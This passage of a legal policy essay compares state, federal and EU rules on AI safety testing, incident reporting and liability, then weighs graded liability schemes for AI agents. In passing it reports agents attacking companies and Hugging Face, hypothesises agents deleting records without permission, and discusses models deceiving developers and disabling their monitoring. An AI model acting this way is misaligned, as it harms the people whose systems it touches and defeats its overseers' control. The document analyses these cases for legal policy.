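A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. This summary can appear in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

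SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test. Each developer describes its own approach and is answerable for departing from it, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to promise little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will probably depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

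Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report, publishes misleading statements or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns more than $500 million a year. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

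Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty provision covers only large ones. The omission matters because a small company with few assets may already have less to fear from a lawsuit.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage safety risks. They can report serious concerns anonymously inside a large company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in a report. Sharing the reports could affect punitive damages, because in California these depend on what a company's leaders knew.

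### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

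New York and California differ most on reporting. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's test is therefore closer to "reason to know", the phrase the Restatements use for dog owners, while California's is closer to actual knowledge.

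Neither law clearly covers what a developer would have found by looking. Anthropic had a transcript of an attack by Claude Opus 4.6 for about seven months before anyone there knew what it showed. Even if that attack had been serious enough to report, California's deadline would probably have run from the discovery in August, not the attack in January. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could ask whether a careful company would have checked sooner.

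New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers must pay its costs. They must also file a statement identifying their major owners and renew it every two years.

### Conduct that would be a crime

Both states' laws define catastrophic risk to include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Prosecutors ordinarily have to prove what a human defendant intended, and neither law specifies how that requirement applies to a model.

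The definition also requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that empties one family's bank account does something the definition describes, but the harm is far too small to count.

Most critical safety incidents involve actual death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer need not report such deception if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

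Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real companies would probably not have qualified. They caused no known deaths or injuries, the losses were apparently far below $1 billion, and the model openly described its actions in its reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls.

If tests that provoke deception are exempt from incident reporting, developers can run them without reporting each bad result. But the authorities may then learn of a dangerous tendency only from a summary in a system card, or after it has caused harm.

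### What injured people can do with the reports

New York's law expressly gives injured people no right to sue over violations. California's law lets only the attorney general seek penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation. Both laws preserve existing claims, so victims can still sue for negligence or a defective product.

Incident reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws, so a victim can't use those laws to get them from the government. A court could still admit the reports as evidence or order the developer to produce its own copy, but a judge would have to decide whether a report was relevant and how to protect any trade secrets in it. Both states let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

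If the developer's published framework promised continuous monitoring of agents and the company had switched it off, a victim could also use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if it causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. But the victim of a small theft might struggle to show that a law about catastrophes was meant to prevent such thefts.

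Following industry practice is not a complete defense either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A developer that skips a cheap and well-known test could face the same argument, even if its competitors skip it too.

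Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York will follow in 2028. The summaries will be anonymous, so they won't prove what a particular developer knew, but they could give the whole industry notice. Once a state has reported that agents at several companies have disabled their monitoring, developers will find it hard to argue that the next case was unforeseeable.

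### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more testing than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2, 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

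A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines. Developers that signed it must send a first report within two days if their model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. They must keep the relevant records for at least five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

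The code would cover more of the recent incidents than the state laws would, because it has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious breach.

| Law or code | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product is hazardous | 24 hours | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million for a related series |
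| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Learning that a model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the Act |

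The AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These rules take effect later, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

A different law, the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, so a family may have a claim if an agent erases its photographs. Purely financial losses are not covered. Companies cannot claim, so a business whose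 server an agent attacks must rely on other law.

Manufacturers hold most of the evidence, so the directive gives claimants several ways to obtain or replace it. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant can obtain a presumption of defect or causation by showing that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

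The disclosure rule alone would not make a developer test its model, because a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose. The presumption about safety rules might give it a reason to test. If a court accepts that the AI Act's duty to evaluate models is a safety rule that triggers this presumption, a developer that skipped the evaluation would have to prove that its model was not defective.

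Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew, so the defense fails if a published test would have revealed the defect. Member states can limit this defense, so the result may vary by country.

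In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Kierans and colleagues note that the Commission abandoned it in early 2025. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as a company's claim over a hacked server, therefore depend largely on national law.

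### A model bill on product liability

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a more direct link between testing and liability. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a draft bill for state legislatures to adopt. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

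Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective must consider whether the developer tested it reasonably before release. The court would look at whether testers were independent and had enough time and access, whether the controls worked under realistic conditions, and whether the developer retested the model after major changes. A failure to test would therefore count against the developer even if nobody could prove what the test would have found. Matching industry practice would not by itself show that the model was safe.

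The bill would also require developers to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. A court would consider, among other things, whether they had documented any decision to release a model "notwithstanding identified risks". If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. American courts can already punish a party for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The bill would require developers to keep records even when they don't expect one.

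Suppose a developer finds that its agent deletes files without permission in one run in 500. It reduces the rate to one in 5,000 and releases the agent. The company's records would prove that it greatly reduced the risk and knowingly accepted what remained, so a good lawyer could use them for either side. Viscusi's experiments suggest that jurors may dwell on the company's decision to accept the remaining risk, and the bill offers no protection to a developer that tested carefully and made a sensible decision.

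Notice would still matter under the bill. A claim for failure to warn would depend on whether a company knew or should have known of the risk. When dividing damages among several liable companies, the court would also consider how much each could find out about the model. A developer with thousands of test records would usually bear a larger share than a shop using the model through a reseller.

### Protecting those who look

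Other proposals would encourage testing by limiting how victims or regulators can use the results. American law already limits the use of repairs as evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, victims cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the defendant disputes that. The rule would help a developer that retrained its model after an accident, but it would not exclude tests that had revealed the fault before anyone was hurt.

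Aviation and medicine protect some safety reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A 2005 federal law gives an evidentiary privilege to certain safety reports that hospitals prepare for specialist organizations, so lawyers generally cannot obtain them, though they can still obtain the patient's medical record.

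That division would be harder to make for AI. A patient has a medical record whether or not the hospital studies its mistakes, but the log of a safety test exists only because the developer ran the test. A privilege that covered only the report to a regulator would do little for the developer, because a victim could still obtain the log. Extending the privilege to the log might deprive the victim of the only proof that the developer knew of the danger.

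A privilege that keeps a developer's test records out of evidence can leave victims better off as a group. In one example, a developer would test its model if victims could prove causation 55 percent of the time, but not if its own records made proof certain. Without the privilege, the developer skips the test, the expected harm is 20 and victims recover 11, leaving 9 uncompensated. With it, the developer tests and repairs the model, the expected harm falls to 4 and victims recover 2.2, leaving 1.8 uncompensated.

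But if the developer would have tested anyway, the privilege only hurts the people injured, who recover 2.2 instead of the full 4. The case for a privilege therefore depends on how many tests developers now avoid for fear of lawsuits, which nobody has measured.

A safe harbor goes further by protecting the developer from liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model's specifications and known failures and keep that information up to date. The bill would reward disclosure, but a patient harmed by a disclosed fault might have a claim only against the doctor.

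Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could encourage AI developers to seek federal certification of their safety practices. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the danger. Victims or taxpayers have to bear any losses above it.

Certification also depends on how good the checks are. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies had followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A developer could likewise pass every required test but avoid running one whose result it feared.

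Researchers including Shayne Longpre have asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise harms victims much less than a protection that keeps warnings out of court, because it leads to more warnings and hides none of them.

### Federal bills and state laws

Congress has not replaced the state laws, but several bills would. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in July 2026. It would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. Developers would report to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the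 reports and help enforce the law.

The bill would also require the largest developers to undergo review by independent, government-licensed organizations. This review would address the complaint that nobody checks compliance with SB 53, and it resembles the neutral oversight that Ramakrishnan thinks liability law needs. According to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

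In return, the bill would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says this would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A critical commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. Both the commentary and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* object that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. If the bill also overrode SB 53's whistleblower protections, it would remove the requirement that employees' warnings reach a company's directors.

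The federal bill would leave states their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. It would not clearly displace ordinary negligence claims, but a state that adopted the Future of Life Institute's bill might have to defend the provisions on testing and records, because developers could argue that these are in effect AI safety rules.

Other proposals overlap with it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity and the Commerce Department 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to Congress, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve how the government tracks AI incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that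 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care could matter more to victims than any reporting deadline, but only if they could sue companies for breaching it.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office released an outline for another bipartisan safety bill. Until Congress acts, developers must follow SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January.

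## Designs for graded liability for AI agents

Testing and reporting laws help establish what a developer knew, but they don't specify how much more a developer with notice should pay than one without it. Some legal scholars look for an answer in older rules on dogs, employees and slaves. Others would hold developers fully liable from the first harm, or rely on ordinary negligence.

### Borrowing from dogs, employees and slaves

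Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, argues that the law on animals, particularly dogs, should apply to AI. Businesses could then foresee what they might owe, and courts would have precedents. The degree of certainty depends on which dog law a court borrows. For a first harm, a careful business would owe nothing under the Restatement but full compensation under a rule like California's bite statute.

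In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) prefers to compare an AI system to an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI system has no money of its own, so Lior would make whoever controls it strictly liable.

Lior has two objections to the comparison with animals. First, the law treats tame and wild animals differently, and it is hard to say which an AI system resembles. People have trained it for a task, but nobody can fully explain its decisions, so a court would struggle to identify a "vicious propensity". Second, animals have their own needs and desires, whereas people build AI systems to serve human purposes.

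The first objection is weaker than it was in 2020 because developers now measure particular tendencies, such as blackmail and unauthorized hacking. Lior also sees little value in distinguishing between tame and wild, since both categories lead to strict liability, but the distinction still determines who pays for the first harm.

The comparison with employees is also hard to apply, because an employer is usually liable only if the employee did something wrongful. When a delivery driver hits a pedestrian, a court can ask what a careful driver would have done, but courts have no similar standard for how a careful AI agent would act.

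Lior also considers the rule for parents, which is closer to a notice rule. Parents are liable for failing to control a child if they knew the child tended to cause that kind of harm. Lior rejects this model partly because it is unclear who would count as an AI system's parent.

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, draw on the Roman rules, mostly about contracts, for slaves who ran businesses. A master who had authorized the slave's business owed its debts in full. Otherwise he generally owed no more than the benefit he had received or the value of the *peculium*, a fund he let the slave manage. Similarly, the owner of an AI system might be fully liable for tasks the owner assigned, while a fixed fund would cover unforeseen contracts.

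One of these rules depended on what the master knew. Suppose the fund held 100, and the slave owed 150 to outsiders and 50 to his master. The master could normally take his 50 first, leaving 50 for the outsiders. If the master had known about the slave's dealings, he had to share the fund in proportion to the debts, so the outsiders received 75 and he received 25.

Heine and Quintavalla don't offer Roman law as a blueprint, and Roman law's emphasis on authorization would suit agent misbehavior poorly. No developer authorizes an agent to delete a customer's records. If only authorized acts led to unlimited liability, the developer's liability would stay limited even if it had watched the agent delete records in tests. Ulpian's rule, which depends on what the master knew, comes closer to what the victim needs.

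Cursi (2026), in *IA*, objects that the slave is the wrong model for AI agents. Roman jurists applied the law of property to slaves but still judged them as people. A master was liable for a slave's wrong only if the slave had acted intentionally or carelessly, and a machine has no state of mind to judge. The master was liable because the slave was under his power, as his free children were, and not because the slave was his property.

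Cursi finds a better precedent in the Roman rule on things thrown or poured from a building into the street. The occupier was liable no matter who had thrown them. The jurists presumed that he had supervised his household badly, and they did not let him prove otherwise. A similar rule made ship operators and innkeepers liable for thefts by their staff. Applied to AI, this presumption would make the developer liable regardless of what it knew, so notice would be irrelevant to compensation.

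### Strict liability from the first harm

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, reaches a similar result by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. American law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous and applies strict liability to them. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, supports this approach because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do. Under a notice rule, that ignorance could reduce their liability.

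Porcaro (2026) argued for strict liability for advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what a careful developer would have done when carrying out cutting-edge research. Porcaro conceded that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data.

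A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would write the idea into state law, but only for disasters. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm can come from a single event or add up over any 12 months, so a hundred $10 million losses in a year could qualify if they counted as property damage.

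Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm their models do without rewarding them for all the good the models do. He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, the developer may train the model to refuse many harmless questions. A general subsidy for AI wouldn't solve this, because the developer would still save money each time the model refused.

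He also doubts that the existing doctrine fits. Courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and powerful models are spreading quickly. Legislators could remove both obstacles, but they would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. An agent that can attack a power grid unaided might qualify, but the answer is less clear for one that only finds flaws in software.

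Strict product liability could have a similar drawback. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax" on safety measures. If a developer adds a filter meant to block every harmful answer, each harmful answer that gets through is a malfunction, however good the filter is.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the harm. A graded rule could likewise be limited to certain uses, covering agents that act on other people's systems but not chatbots that answer medical questions.

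### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover the most worrying cases. If harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", the victim cannot point to a precaution that the developer failed to take. The developer was careful in everything except its decision to build or release the model, and Weil thinks negligence law does not examine that decision.

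Ramakrishnan replies that it can. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge remarked in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers whose defenses he found all maintained that they had taken reasonable precautions.

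Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows such a claim, but it may be hard to win. The Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that nobody should take. Someone harmed by an AI agent would have to persuade a jury that a model useful to millions of people should not have been released. Test results would help because they show how large a risk the developer accepted. Without them, Weil's concern remains serious.

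### Harm larger than the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows the expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming that a strictly liable developer loses all its assets if the disaster happens.

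| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one is best for everyone. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts require the advanced program, the developer will adopt it, because paying 50 and owing nothing is cheaper than paying 60.

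But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend 200 to avoid an expected cost of 60, so it would do better to buy the basic program and risk bankruptcy. In Ramakrishnan's example, then, negligence gives the developer enough incentive to adopt the advanced program but not the comprehensive one, though he thinks it gives a significant incentive to adopt either.

AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses Weil's proposal to make developers pay more before a catastrophe happens, by letting people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Suppose one in every 1,000 incidents of a certain kind would cause $200 billion in harm, most of which the developer could never pay. Charging the developer an extra $200 million for each smaller incident would roughly make up the difference. This amount is hard to set because nobody knows how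 often a small incident would have become a disaster.

### Which agent has the bad record

A graded rule must first define what corresponds to the ox. The ox could be one running copy of a model, the weights (the learned numbers that all copies share), a named version, or the whole product with its instructions and tools.

It makes more sense to attach notice to a model's weights than to each copy. Copies tend to behave alike, and a developer running a million of them could otherwise plead lack of notice the first time each one caused harm. But the same weights can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, as the experiment with OpenClaw suggested. A court could presume that notice about a model covers every product built on it, and let the developer prove that different tools or instructions made the earlier misbehavior irrelevant.

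The presumption should extend to later versions until the developer shows that it has corrected the fault. Otherwise, a developer could avoid legal notice of the fault by making a minor update, because any further training changes the weights.

### Whose report counts, and for which acts

The rabbis required witnesses to testify in court in front of the owner, while New York lets a jury infer notice from almost any evidence. If only a regulator's finding counted as notice, a developer would have less reason to fear its own tests, but it could ignore a bad result until the regulator found the problem. If every complaint counted, a company with millions of users would have notice of nearly everything. One compromise would count a developer's own test results, confirmed reports from deployers, and findings that an outside evaluator can reproduce.

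The number of incidents is weaker evidence of a dangerous propensity in an AI agent than it was in an ox. Three gorings on three days revealed a habit in one animal, but three deletions in a day may reveal little about an agent that has completed ten million tasks. They may still matter a great deal if each one destroyed a hospital's records. The rule should consider how often the agent misbehaves, how much harm it does, and whether the developer has had time to respond.

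The later harm must also match the warning. If an agent deletes test records without permission, its owner has notice that it may delete a customer's records, weaker notice that it may overwrite them, and hardly any notice that it may insult the customer. Requiring too close a match would reward developers for describing each fault as narrowly as possible, while accepting too loose a match would turn the knowledge that models make mistakes into notice of every mistake. One useful test is whether repairing the first fault would probably have prevented the second. If the agent deletes and overwrites records because it doesn't check its permissions, a warning about one should cover the other.

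### Retraining and a clean record

Retraining should be able to restore an agent's clean record, because developers would otherwise gain less from repairing a model. But the developer should have to prove that the repair worked. For example, to be 95 percent confident that an agent now deletes records in at most one run in 5,000, the developer would need about 15,000 independent runs without a deletion.

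Those runs should resemble the conditions in which the agent misbehaved, just as Maimonides required an ox that gored on the Sabbath to be tested on the Sabbath. They should also be hard for the model to recognize as tests. The old version should keep its record as long as any customer uses it.

### Deployers and users of open weights

Roman law offers a useful rule for transfers. Liability followed the slave to a buyer, but a master who had known of the wrong stayed liable after the sale. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer's liability would still depend on the notice it had when it supplied the model, and a deployer would have notice once it received a clear warning. A deployer that never received the warning would be liable only for dangers it should have discovered. The victim could sue either party but could not recover the same loss twice.

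The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts deployers from liability because they often cannot test or repair the underlying model. This protects small businesses, but it also removes an incentive for deployers who have read a warning about an agent to take easy precautions, such as denying it access to their only copy of records.

Open weights are harder to deal with because anyone can download and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The bill would make a developer liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. An example from Ramakrishnan supports a narrower rule for ordinary harm. If a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, he thinks the developer should not be liable unless it had reason to distrust the university.

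If the original model already had the fault that caused the harm, the developer's notice should still count. The developer should publish a warning about known faults with the weights and tell known users about any faults it discovers later. Someone who downloads the model after that could hardly claim not to know about them.

### Surrendering a model

A graded rule might also let a developer who had no warning surrender the model instead of paying damages, as a Roman master could surrender a slave. Wilson's *Governing “Things”* connects the old practice of putting animals and objects on trial with the modern remedy of algorithmic disgorgement, in which an authority makes a company delete a model, typically one built with improperly obtained data.

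Deleting a model is more like stoning the ox than surrendering it, because it may protect the public but gives the victim nothing. It also works only if the developer controls every copy. Withdrawing a model from sale is easier to reverse and lets the developer study the fault, but the company's staff may keep using it.

Giving the victim a copy of the model would be worse. The developer would still have the model, whereas a Roman master who surrendered a slave lost him. The victim would receive software that has already done harm and may be too expensive to run. If the weights had been secret, the transfer could also let others misuse them.

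Giving the victim exclusive ownership would prevent the owner from keeping a copy of the agent, but the agent's value could still be far above or below the amount of the claim. If a leading model is worth billions of dollars, its developer will always pay a $10 million claim to keep it. A small company's specialized agent might be worth $50,000, and surrendering it for the same claim would leave the victim $9.95 million short.

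Handing over the agent's earnings makes more sense than handing over the agent, because money is useful to the victim and the developer cannot keep a copy of it. A law could limit the liability of a developer who had no warning of the danger to what the agent had earned in the previous year. But companies can shift earnings to an affiliate or give an agent away to attract customers, so the law would also need a minimum payment or compulsory insurance.

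### One deletion under four rules

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records and causes a loss of $10 million. Besides negligence and strict liability, two graded rules could apply. Under a half-then-full rule, the developer pays half the loss, or all of it if the developer had notice of the agent's dangerous propensity. Under a capped rule, the developer pays no more than the agent's earnings unless the developer knew, or should have known, of the danger.

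The comparison assumes that:

- one company is both developer and deployer, and it can pay the whole loss;
- the customer can prove that the agent caused the loss, and was not at fault;
- no contract limits the claim, and the law allows compensation for lost records;
- the agent has earned $3 million, and half damages have no separate cap;
- there are no punitive damages or legal costs.

In the first case, the developer did not test for unauthorized deletion, and a reasonable developer would not have either. In the second, the agent deleted records in tests, and the developer carelessly released it unchanged and without a warning. In the third, the developer found the same fault and retrained the agent, which then passed a demanding retest. Passing restored the agent's clean record, although a rare fault remained.

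| Rule | No test | Tested, released unchanged | Tested, retrained and retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0 | $10 million | 0 |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Half, then full | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Cap lost on knowledge | $3 million | $10 million | $3 million |

The test result affects liability most under negligence and not at all under strict liability. If retraining did not restore a clean record, the developer in the third case would owe $10 million under both the half-then-full rule and the capped rule, as much as a developer that had ignored the test.

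The first case also assumes that nobody could blame the developer for not testing. Suppose instead that a court would find, 40 percent of the time, that it should have run the test. An untested developer would then expect to pay $4 million under negligence ($6 million less than if it had tested the agent and released it unchanged), $7 million under the half-then-full rule ($3 million less) and $5.8 million under the capped rule ($4.2 million less). Of the three rules that depend on notice, half-then-full therefore gives developers the smallest reward for not testing.

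The results also depend on how much the agent has earned and how much the developer can pay. If the agent had earned $50 million, the cap would not matter and the developer would owe $10 million whether or not it knew of the danger. If the developer had only $4 million in total, it would pay that amount under both strict liability and the half-then-full rule, with or without the test. Notice would then not change what the customer received, unless an insurer or another company paid the rest.

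A real customer might recover less than the table suggests, because a contract would often limit the claim. Courts might also treat the loss as purely financial and reject a negligence claim, even if the developer had seen the agent delete records in tests.
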